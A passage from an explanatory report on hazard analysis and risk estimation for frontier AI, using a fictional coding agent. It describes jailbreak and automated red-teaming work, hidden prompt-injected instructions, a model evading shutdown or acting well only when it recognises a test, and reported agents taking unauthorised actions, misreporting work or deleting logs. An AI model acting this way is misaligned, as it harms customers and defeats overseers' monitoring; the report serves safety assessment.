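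Finally, STPA produces long lists. The small table above has ten commands with four unsafe forms each, which makes 40 cases, and looking for explanations in four places for each case makes 160 questions. A real system could easily have ten times as many commands. Mylius handles this by choosing the losses that matter most and, in the third stage, keeping only the unsafe commands that could lead to them. If the company cares most about lost databases, for instance, it can set aside a "read" command that arrives late. This works as long as the company has chosen the right losses. A team that looked only at lost databases would also set aside the case in which the agent reads patients' records and sends them to a stranger.

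Mylius also expects companies to object that they lack the expertise and the time. Someone who already works in system safety can learn the method in a few weeks, and a company can reuse much of one analysis in the next. Mylius recommends a trial:

- One or two people take a single threat and analyse it with STPA, interviewing those who know the system well.
- The company compares the results with the hazards it had already found by its usual methods.
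- It fixes any new problems and repeats the analysis to see whether the fixes work.
- It keeps track of the hours spent, the new scenarios found and how severe the losses would be.

This includes a comparison, so it would produce better evidence than Google's pilot. The evidence would be better still if the two groups worked separately until both had finished. Mylius also wants AI companies to say in their safety frameworks which method they use to find hazards. At present, an outsider who reads that a company "identified" its main risks often cannot judge how thoroughly it looked for them.

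### Starting from what the system can do

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, estimates how likely and how severe accidents are by tracing the paths that lead to them. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt it to AI. They replace the usual list of parts with a list of the system's "aspects", which include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). In this "aspect-oriented hazard analysis", analysts go through a classification of aspects to find hazards, then trace paths from the aspects to harm in society and from that harm back to the aspects.

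One of the coding agent's capabilities is finding flaws in software. It may also know how clinics store their records, and its affordances include working for five days without supervision. Someone who considers these together might realise that a criminal could pay for the agent and use it to lock a clinic's records for ransom. The STPA above would not reveal this danger because it assumes the customer wants to keep the database.

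The method also directs attention to a model's affordances and the setting in which people use it. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and cover these other factors less systematically. For example, a model that can write an attack program is much more dangerous if it can also run the program.

Aspects can't provide a complete list either. With 20 capabilities, 20 fields of knowledge and 20 affordances, there are 8,000 combinations of one of each. Wisakanto and colleagues have the analysts sample hazards that lie near one another, which is sensible, but the sample can miss hazards. A capability that nobody has tested for may not be on the list. They acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety.

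Unlike STPA, this method estimates likelihood and severity, but only in broad bands, such as powers of ten, because there isn't enough data for precise figures. A band can be enough for a decision. If the company's tolerance is one lost database a year and the estimate is between ten and a hundred, the risk exceeds the tolerance wherever in that range the true figure lies.

### New guide words for HAZOP

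Some engineers would rather adapt HAZOP than replace it. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, proposes new guide words that include "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Chambers works in HSE's science division, but the proposal is not HSE policy. The paper's example is a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. A team applying "misinterpretation" to the vehicle's sensor input finds that it might mistake a shiny floor for open space and hit someone. "Drift" covers the possibility that the vehicle's performance gets worse as the factory changes.

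Chambers applies the guide words mainly to the vehicle's sensing, training data and level of confidence. A team could also apply old and new guide words together to the coding agent's inputs, outputs and permissions.

| Guide word | Applied to | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Input: a database's name | The agent takes a live database for a test one |
| As well as | Input: a customer's code | The code contains an attacker's instructions |
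| Overconfidence | Output: a progress message | The agent says that a backup exists after seeing only a file called "backup" |
| More | Permission: a password | The password opens every database, not just the one the job requires |
| Late | Permission: its removal | The agent still has the password a week after the job ended |

The original guide words work best on permissions, because people design permissions and can write down exactly what they intend. A database administrator can say which databases a job requires, so "more" has as clear a meaning for permissions as it does for a feed line.

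The new words cover only known kinds of failure. "Overconfidence" is on the list because engineers already know that AI systems can be confidently wrong. If a future model fails in an entirely new way, there will be no word for it until somebody notices the problem. Chambers presents the method as a first step, suitable for simple AI systems, and a factory vehicle has a much narrower job than a frontier model. Still, most engineers in industry already know HAZOP and can start using a few extra words the day they learn them.

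Chambers also adapts FMEA but keeps the risk priority number, which still ranks some failures below less severe ones. An attack on the vehicle's sensors, with the highest severity of 10, ranks below a route-planning fault with a severity of 7.

The study's treatment of safeguards may be its most useful part for frontier AI. In one scenario, a navigation error that could cause a collision occurs once in ten years. Four safeguards, including a program that looks for unusual behaviour and a person who can take over by remote control, reduce the chance of a collision to one in a million a year. Chambers warns that the program may fail together with the navigation system if both learned from similar data. If it always did, it would offer no protection, and the chance would rise to one in 100,000 a year. That is exactly the limit set for this scenario, so any further weakness would exceed it. An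 AI company that uses one model to check another should also calculate the risk if both fail together.

### Fishbone and bow-tie diagrams

Koessler and Schuett recommend two simpler methods that take little time to AI companies, along with other methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They left out many engineering methods for testing hardware reliability because they expect hardware failures to matter much less for catastrophic AI risks.

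In a fishbone diagram, the team writes an unwanted event at the head of a fish and draws a bone for each category of cause, such as people, equipment or management. It then keeps asking "why?" along each bone until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett suggest using the diagram before a test to work out how a model might avoid being shut down. One bone could be the researchers, whom the model might persuade, and another the test procedure, which might leave the model unwatched during a shift handover. The categories keep the team from considering only the model and overlooking causes such as the handover. But if the team leaves out a category, it will probably miss the causes in it.

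A bow-tie diagram has the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The team then adds the safeguards that should stop each cause from leading to the event, and those that should limit the harm afterwards. For the coding agent, the event could be a command to delete a live database, and the causes include a misread name and an attacker's hidden instruction. Clearer names would help prevent the misreading but would do nothing about the hidden instruction, and the diagram makes that gap obvious. The safeguards on the right are the company's copy of the database and the customer's own backup.

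Both diagrams treat causes as separate lines, which makes them easy to read but hides connections. The bow-tie might show a limited password on the left and the customer's backup on the right as independent safeguards, but a careless customer may have neither. Koessler and Schuett also warn that a bow-tie often records only what people already know, and that a company must protect some of these diagrams because they would show an attacker where to strike.

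Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow-tie and turning to STPA for the complicated issues, which seems right for the coding agent. After an afternoon with a bow-tie, the team would see that the company's copy is the main protection against every cause on the left. That safeguard and the decisions around it would therefore be the best place to spend several weeks on STPA. A team with more time could use guide words for the agent's permissions and an analysis of aspects for deliberate misuse.

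### Who has to take part, and how often

The change of method also changes the team. The roster for the coding agent includes people who know the model, its customers and its attackers, but nobody who knows how a version actually gets released. An STPA needs the release manager, a member of the committee and the engineer who would have to switch the agent off at night, because they know where practice differs from the official procedure. For example, the rules might require the committee's approval for every new version, while the release manager knows that small updates go out without it and that engineers have started to count a new model as a small update. An approval could then stay in force for too long.

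A HAZOP needs most of the team in the room for weeks, whereas in the trial that Mylius recommends, one or two analysts do most of the work and collect details from people who know the system. A release manager may also speak more freely in private than in front of the committee about rules that people ignore. But specialists don't hear one another this way, so the analysts should bring the core group together at least twice, once to correct the diagram and once to look for loss scenarios.

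The team needs to repeat this analysis. US rules allow chemical companies five years between updates, which would be far too long for an AI company that may replace its model several times a year. Koessler and Schuett call for new assessments at regular intervals, whenever circumstances change, and before each stage of training, including small trial runs, the main run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). For the coding agent, a new tool, a new kind of customer or a serious incident should also prompt a review.

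Analysts don't always have to start again when they repeat an STPA. Mylius points out that the control diagram shows which commands a change affects. If the company installs a new model, the committee's commands stay the same, but the analysts have to go through the agent's commands again and check every test result that the committee relies on. If the company only changes how customers hand over passwords, the analysts can concentrate on the rows for the customer and the agent.

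Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Customers' databases grow, so a safeguard that could copy nearly all of them in January may fail on a third of them by December, even though the model and the software have not changed. Chambers warns that reviews can miss such changes whether they follow a calendar or wait for a trigger. The company should also measure every week how many of the safeguard's copies it can restore.

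## Looking for unlisted failures and estimating what remains

An automatic emergency brake can work as designed and still fail to stop for a pedestrian because its camera cannot pick out a dark coat on an unlit road. The car industry's standard for such accidents, in which no part breaks, is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the designers specified the wrong behaviour or that the system doesn't perform well enough. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), an insufficiency may produce hazardous behaviour only in a specific circumstance, called a triggering condition. In the braking example, the triggering condition is the dark coat on the unlit road.

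ISO sorts scenarios by whether anyone knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The same grid works for the coding agent:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The agent deletes a database that holds only test data | The agent meets a live database with "test" in its name |
| Unknown | A customer uses a rare programming language, and the agent copes | On a computer set to the Thai calendar, where 2026 is 2569, the agent takes this year's records for 543 years old and deletes them |

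The last cell has an entry only because the example is fictional. Engineers can design against a hazardous scenario once they know about it, so they aim to find unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A car maker must evaluate known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). It must also monitor its cars on the road after release (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025). ISO gives no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are, but it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

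An AI company needs a wider scope than a car maker. The ISO standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, which are among the gravest dangers of frontier AI. An AI company therefore has to look for situations that only an attacker would create, as well as those that customers might encounter by accident.

### Red teams and outside contests

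Open-ended red teaming is the most direct way to search for unlisted failures, because testers can follow up anything odd the model does. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by size, from fewer than 100 people to more than 1,000, and by whether the participants were expert red-teamers, subject-matter experts or crowdworkers.

Some of the most experienced testers work for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that they got past the safeguards of every system they tested, although the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes its findings to the company, which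 tries to fix the problem and reports back.

Red teams often start too late and know too little about customers. *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 15 red teamers, found that testing often took place just before release, with little contact with users. A tester who has never spoken to a customer in Bangkok, for example, is unlikely to think of testing dates in the Thai calendar.

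Red teams, like hazard teams, should not share notes until all have finished. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. A second trial requires a different person to start again without seeing the first expert's results.

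Kaur also shows how to weigh a campaign that finds nothing. Suppose a team would find a serious flaw in 90% of unsafe agents, but would also report a serious flaw in 10% of acceptable agents. Finding nothing is nine times as likely with an acceptable agent as with an unsafe one (90% against 10%). If the team reported a flaw in 85% of acceptable agents, finding nothing would be only 1.5 times as likely (15% against 10%). By the same reasoning, AISI's success against every system doesn't show which is safest, and the time it took to succeed against each one is more useful.

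These percentages are illustrative, and a company has to measure its own. It could plant a known flaw in a copy of the coding agent and count how many teams find it. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build models suitable for this test but almost never report how often their testers succeed.

Outside submissions bring in people the company would not have thought to hire. OpenAI's 2023 contest, the Preparedness Challenge, was part of its work on "unknown unknowns". OpenAI graded the entries, which came in half a dozen languages, on technical rigour, uniqueness, possible damage and clarity. The best included a proof of concept and showed what AI added to existing tools. Besides the ideas about medical doses and aircraft, the winning entries described ways to cause a financial crisis and to pick targets for blackmail. Today's models are far more capable, so the contest is now more useful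 as an example of how to ask for ideas than as a list of dangers.

In 2025, a contest on Kaggle, a data science website, invited the public to attack gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Researchers widely discussed several of the attacks in public, according to *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025). Such discussion lets people improve on each other's attacks, but a hundred entries then amount to far fewer than a hundred independent searches.

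### Automated probing

In automated probing, researchers use a program, often another AI model, to attack the model under test. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such a program with three human experts on gpt-oss-20b. The program started with examples in six categories, altered them repeatedly and kept the variants that worked better or differed from the rest. With the same number of queries, it found 47 confirmed failures and the experts found 12. Without a rule that favoured variety, the program kept producing versions of the same attack.

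This is one study of one fairly small model. Equal numbers of queries also don't mean equal costs, and the totals alone don't show whether the program found the experts' 12. OpenAI has since trained a model to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports strong results but acknowledges that people may find kinds of attack that the model misses. A company therefore still needs human testers, who can spend their time on unusual ideas if a program handles the routine ones.

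Automation also makes it practical to ask a model the same question thousands of times, which matters because its answers vary by chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once for 74.0% of them.

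Drawing that many answers takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model to make it give harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered copy gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give that answer, the estimate for the original is one in 10,000. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than repeatedly sampling the original model. But even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several powers of ten, so a precise figure for one request is a poor guide to similar requests.

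Repetition alone also produces few distinct failures. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most of the extra answers are refusals or near-copies of the same failure. It adds that developers have to repeat the search at several points during training.

### Why attack success rates are often not comparable

Red teamers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that an attack achieved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing these rates often proves little. In one example, researchers reported a rate of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. But for each request, they had picked the most harmful-looking of 392 answers when testing their own attack, and had generated only one answer when testing the rival.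 If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested a smaller Llama 2 model without any attack. They made 160 plain requests 50 times each, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer that counted as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attacks on that model had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it would not have violated the AI companies' policies on any reasonable reading.

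The judge, which is often another AI model, can also distort the result. Suppose half of the attacks on each of two models really succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the attacks on both. It could still report a rate of 60% for one model and 46% for the other:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge counts, out of 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, out of 50 | 15 | 8 |
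| Reported successes, out of 100 | 60 | 46 |

To compare two versions of the coding agent, the company should use the same requests, number of tries and definition of success for both. It should also have people check the judge's accuracy on each version. A tester who only wants to know whether a failure is possible can skip these steps, because one genuine example is enough.

### Estimating the chance of a new type of failure

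Suppose the 300 trial customers have each given the coding agent 20 jobs, which makes 6,000 runs. The company's logs show 120 runs with a failure, each of a single type:

| Type of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reports an unfinished job as finished | 46 |
| Overwrites work that the customer had not saved | 31 |
| Leaves a rented server running | 22 |
| Tries to delete live data that it took for test data | 12 |
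| Uses a password that the job did not require | 5 |
| Switches off a virus scanner | 1 |
| Emails one of the customer's clients | 1 |
| Posts private code on a public forum | 1 |
| Deletes its own log | 1 |

The Good-Turing estimate uses only the last four rows. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If $s$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of observations, the chance that the next observation shows a new type is about:

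$$\frac{s}{n}$$

To see why, take any of the 120 failures and suppose it came last. It would have been a new type only if no other failure was of the same type, which is true of four of the 120. So the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 4/120, or 3.3%.

The company would rather know the chance per run. Counting all 6,000 runs as observations, with "no failure" as one more type, gives 4/6,000, or one in 1,500. At 200,000 runs a year, about 133 would fail in ways not seen in the trial. If one in 100 of those failures destroyed a database, the company would lose about 1.3 databases a year from unlisted failures alone, which is more than the one a year it tolerates.

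The result depends on how the team groups failures. If it treated the five password failures as five types because they involved different systems, $s$ would be nine and the estimate would rise to 300 runs a year. The team should agree on how to group failures before counting them.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to automated software testing, which he compares to ecologists looking for new species in a rainforest. He tried it on six programs, with 8.2 months of testing in total, and it was reasonably accurate even though the testing tool used earlier results to choose its inputs. The estimate gives the chance that the tool's next input reveals something new. That can help a team decide whether to keep the tool running, but it doesn't predict what customers will experience.

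Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply it to software users, as in the trial above. They describe $s/n$ as a cautious upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect nobody saw in testing. On average, this is right. If defect $i$ turns up in a share $p_i$ of observations, and $U$ is the combined share of all the defects that the sample missed, then:

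$$\text{average of } \frac{s}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \;\geq\; \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n} = \text{average of } U$$

A company has only one sample, however, and a bound that holds on average can fail in that sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated software with 20 equally common defects, and their own results show the problem:

| Observations | Average estimate | Average true share unseen | Samples in which the bound held |
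|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

With 25 observations, the estimate was too low in 47% of samples. The paper's claim that the estimate errs toward overstating the risk, "never understating it", is wrong for any single small sample, though the paper does mention that a developer can add a margin for sampling error.

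The estimate also needs an accurate count of how often each failure happened. If the support desk merges duplicate reports, every type appears once and $s/n$ is 100%. If customers report only what annoys them, a common but unnoticed failure looks rare. The company should take its figures from automatic logs and have someone read a random sample of runs that nobody complained about.

Fixing a failure can expose new ones. In 46 trial runs, the agent stopped early and reported the job as finished. Once engineers fix that, such runs will last days longer and may fail in ways that no trial run lasted long enough to reveal. The estimate applies only to the software tested in the trial, so the company has to collect new data after the fix.

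### When a test finds no failures

If none of the 6,000 trial runs destroyed a database, the true rate could still be above zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit. With a true rate of $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The company can then say with 95% confidence that the agent destroys a database in fewer than one in 2,000 runs, which still allows up to 100 losses a year. To show that the rate is no more than one loss a year, the company would need 600,000 runs without a loss, or three years of full use.

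Kaur applies the rule to the tests that AI companies publish. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used test set, the result shows only that its harm rate is below 0.57%. A model that responds harmfully to one in 1,000 prompts would pass such a test 59% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, so these tests are useful for common harms but weak for rare ones.

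The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but runs by the same customer tend to resemble each other. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per customer and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 20 runs per customer and a correlation of 0.1, the trial's 6,000 runs count as about 2,070 independent runs. The limit rises to one in 690 runs, or 290 losses a year. Kaur treats this as a rough adjustment.

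Testing one step on the path to harm often takes much less work. The copying safeguard, for example, has to prevent at least three quarters of the four losses expected each year. If the company randomly picks 12 of the at-risk databases and successfully restores all 12 from the safeguard's copies, it can be 95% confident that the safeguard fails less than a quarter of the time. The test would also have caught the fault with large databases. If 40% of databases are too large to copy, the chance of picking 12 that all work is $0.6^{12}$, or 0.2%. The weak point is the estimate of four losses a year, which has to be right for the conclusion to hold.

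In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use tests that found no harmful answers to forecast the risk from a larger number of requests. They estimate each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, then use the ten highest probabilities to work out how the maximum would grow with more requests. Suppose the highest probability is $10^{-4}$ among 100 requests and $10^{-3}$ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3. In their model, it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast maximum is $10^{-2.25}$ for 10,000 requests and about $10^{-1.69}$, or one in 49, for 100,000.

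When the method used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Its forecasts of the most dangerous request were too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that requests after release will resemble those in the test, and that users won't change their approach in response to the model's answers.

### Where the estimates break down for AI

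Good-Turing and the rule of three can estimate the risk from ordinary customers, but not from attackers, who don't send random requests. Suppose a hidden instruction that makes the coding agent delete a database would appear by accident once in a billion runs. Once a criminal discovers it, the agent could receive it every day. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, warn that rare inputs can become much more common when the mix of inputs changes, especially if someone chooses them deliberately. The risk from attackers depends on how much skill and time an attack takes, so AISI's figure of seven hours is more useful for assessing it than any count of clean runs.

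Test prompts may not resemble ordinary use either. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. That might not matter if the test prompts resembled real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those to compare them with.

New models make old failure counts unreliable. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anyone relying on the earlier models' record would have underestimated the risk. The same could happen when the coding agent's makers replace its model, even if customers see no difference.

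A model may also behave well because it has recognised the test. Ten thousand clean runs would then show only how it behaves when watched, and another ten thousand would add almost nothing. Finding a planted flaw gives false reassurance here, because testers may find it easily in a copy of the model that does not hide it. The company can make tests look more like real jobs and compare the results with logs of real use, but a model that recognises both kinds of monitoring could still mislead the company.

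Some severe failures are too rare to measure. Wu and Hilton point out that a sample with no failures cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Kaur calculates that, for harms rarer than about one in 70,000 prompts, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would be weak evidence that the rate was half as high. The Good-Turing estimate also ignores severity. It counts emailing a client and posting private code as one new type each, and it would count helping someone to make a weapon the same way.

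### When to stop searching

The company should write its stopping rules before the search begins, when nobody knows which rule would allow a release. For the coding agent, they could be:

- **Ordinary use.** The team fixes its list of failure types and gives the agent 3,000 new jobs like those of real customers. It stops if none shows a new type, because unlisted failures then occur in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, with 95% confidence.
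- **Automated attacks.** The team stops a program when its recent findings are nearly all of known types, and switches to a different program or to people.
- **Human attacks.** The team stops when two groups with different backgrounds, working separately, have each found the planted flaw and neither has found a new severe failure.
- **Catastrophic failures.** No number of clean tests is enough. The company needs a safeguard that works whatever the agent does, or has to restrict what the agent can reach.

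The rule for ordinary use avoids the weakness of the Good-Turing bound in small samples, because the new jobs aren't used to make the list. But the company can't repeat the test until the agent passes. An agent with unlisted failures in one in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing a single test, and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. After a failed test, the team should find out why it missed the new type of failure, search that area and use a larger set of jobs next time.

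If the release date arrives before the search is finished, the team should report this and state the upper limit it has reached on the failure rate. A trial with no database lost in 6,000 runs can still be consistent with up to 100 databases lost a year, and the people who decide on the release should see both figures.

### When to reopen an assessment

Besides the changes that prompt a new hazard analysis, the search results need triggers of their own:

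| Event | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Engineers replace or retrain the model | Repeats the tests and starts the failure counts again from zero |
| Engineers fix a common failure | Collects new trial data, since runs may now go further |
| At least 20 runs in a month show failures that are not on the trial's list | Searches the area where they occur |
| One failure destroys a live database | Re-estimates every step that led to it |
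| An outside tester gets past a safeguard | Recalculates every risk that depends on it |
| A similar system causes a serious incident elsewhere | Checks whether the coding agent could do the same |

The trigger of 20 comes from the trial. At 133 a year, the company should expect about 11 such runs a month, and chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one month in 100. A lower trigger would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. The team should keep using the trial's original list for this count, even after adding the new types to its working list, because the expected figure applies only to the original list.

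The company should act on a single incident of serious harm, even if it happened at another organisation, because other organisations' incidents can reveal a danger that its own tests missed. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. After such news, the coding agent's makers could check within a day whether their isolated test machines can reach the internet.

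## Turning expert judgement into estimates of likelihood and severity

Tests of the coding agent can show how often it mistakes live data for test data, but not how many of the affected customers will have a usable backup. Few customers would let an AI company test their backups, so the company has to ask people who know about backups and turn their answers into a number. Engineers call this expert elicitation.

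There is even less evidence about graver dangers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a panel judging cyberattacks has decades of incident data, while one judging biological attacks has to reason about attacks that have never happened. The nuclear industry had a similar problem with reactor accidents. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts spent multiple years on a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants, estimating hundreds of quantities.

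### How an ordinary meeting distorts an estimate

Suppose the agent has deleted a customer's live database, and three people estimate the chance that the customer has no usable backup. The head of customer support thinks it is 3%, because customers who report lost files nearly always say they have a backup. A security engineer who has helped companies recover from attacks thinks it is 15%. A database administrator thinks it is 30%, because many companies have never tried to restore from a backup. The average is 16%. Without the copying safeguard, the agent would delete about 40 live databases a year, so at 16% the company should expect about 6.4 of them a year to be lost for good.

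Suppose the three discuss the question in a meeting, and the head of support gives his estimate of 3% first. People who hear a number tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If the other two move halfway towards 3%, they will say 9% and 16.5%, and the average will fall to 9.5%, or 3.8 lost databases a year. Seniority makes this worse, since an engineer may not want to tell the head of a department that his figure is five times too low.

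The gap between the highest and lowest estimates has also halved, from 27 percentage points to 13.5. The three seem to agree more than they did, although nobody has offered any evidence.

### Delphi

RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefit of a group without these effects. The experts never have to meet:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same question and background material.
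2. Each expert answers alone and writes down the reasons.
3. The facilitator circulates a summary without names. It gives the spread of the answers, the main arguments and the reasoning behind any outliers.
4. Each expert revises the estimate or keeps it.
5. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle, or for a number of rounds fixed in advance.

In a Delphi study, the others would see the head of support's 3% as one of three anonymous estimates, alongside the administrator's point about untested backups. Anonymity doesn't remove all the pressure to conform, because an expert who sees that no one else gave a similar estimate may move towards the middle to fit in. The facilitator can ask everyone who changes an estimate to say which argument convinced them.

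The main drawback is time, because an AI company could replace its model before the study is finished. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a shorter version of Delphi that brings back discussion, but only after everyone has given a private estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how the research organisation SaferAI uses it. Experts give four figures for each quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to make them less overconfident.

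The experts then discuss their answers to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, so they don't have to agree. In the backup example, they might discover that the head of support was estimating how many customers have no backup, while the administrator was also counting backups that don't work. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these mathematically.

Before combining the ranges, the analyst has to put them on the same footing, because one expert may be 60% confident and another 90%. A simple way is to stretch each range in proportion. If $B$ is the best guess, $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper limits, $C$ is the expert's confidence and $S$ is the level the analyst wants, the new limits are:

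$$L' = B - (B - L)\frac{S}{C} \qquad U' = B + (U - B)\frac{S}{C}$$

If the security engineer's best guess is 15% and he is 60% confident that the truth lies between 9% and 25%, his 90% range is 6% to 30%.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi gives every expert an equal say, even though some are better at estimating than others. In 1991 Roger Cooke, a mathematician, set out an alternative that weights experts by their performance on "seed questions", whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For the coding agent, one seed question could be what share of the customers who reported lost files last year got them back.

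For each question, the expert gives three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it has a 50% chance of falling below and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. If $p_i$ are these expected shares, $s_i$ are the actual shares and $N$ is the number of questions, the calibration score is:

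$$C = \text{Prob}\left(\chi^2_3 \;\geq\; 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

The sum measures how far the actual shares are from the expected ones, and $\chi^2_3$ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave uselessly wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst sets a background range wide enough to hold everyone's answers. If $r_i$ is the share of that range that falls in bin $i$, the expert's information score is $\sum p_i \ln(p_i/r_i)$, averaged over the questions.

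An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst then scales the weights so that they add up to one. Here are fictional results for ten seed questions, with a cut-off of 0.05:

| | Database administrator | Security engineer | Head of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin, lowest to highest | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
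| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Information | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Final weight | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Estimate for the backup question | 30% | 15% | 3% |

Half of the true answers fell outside the head of support's ranges, when only one in ten should have. He gave the narrowest ranges and was wrong the most often. The combined estimate is the weighted average:

$$P = \sum_i w_i P_i = 0.67 \times 30\% + 0.33 \times 15\% + 0 \times 3\% \approx 25\%$$

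With equal weights, the estimate was 16%, which raises the expected loss from 6.4 databases a year to 10 and the share of losses that the copying safeguard has to prevent from 84% to 90%. The company would then have to restore 29 randomly chosen copies without a failure, instead of 18, to show with 95% confidence that the safeguard is good enough.

But ten questions are too few to give stable weights. If one of the two answers that fell above the security engineer's ranges had been just inside, his calibration would have risen to 0.71 and the combined estimate would have dropped to 22%. The company should publish the equal-weight result next to the weighted one, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the seed questions.

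### Experts who linked test scores to cyberattacks

A model's score on a test of hacking skills doesn't measure how much harm the model could do. SaferAI has used the IDEA protocol to connect the two. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot of this approach, which covered one step of an attack on a large company. The researchers asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware, given that it had completed the earlier steps. They told the experts that the chance was 25% without AI. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they then asked what the chance would be if that task were the hardest the group's AI model could solve.

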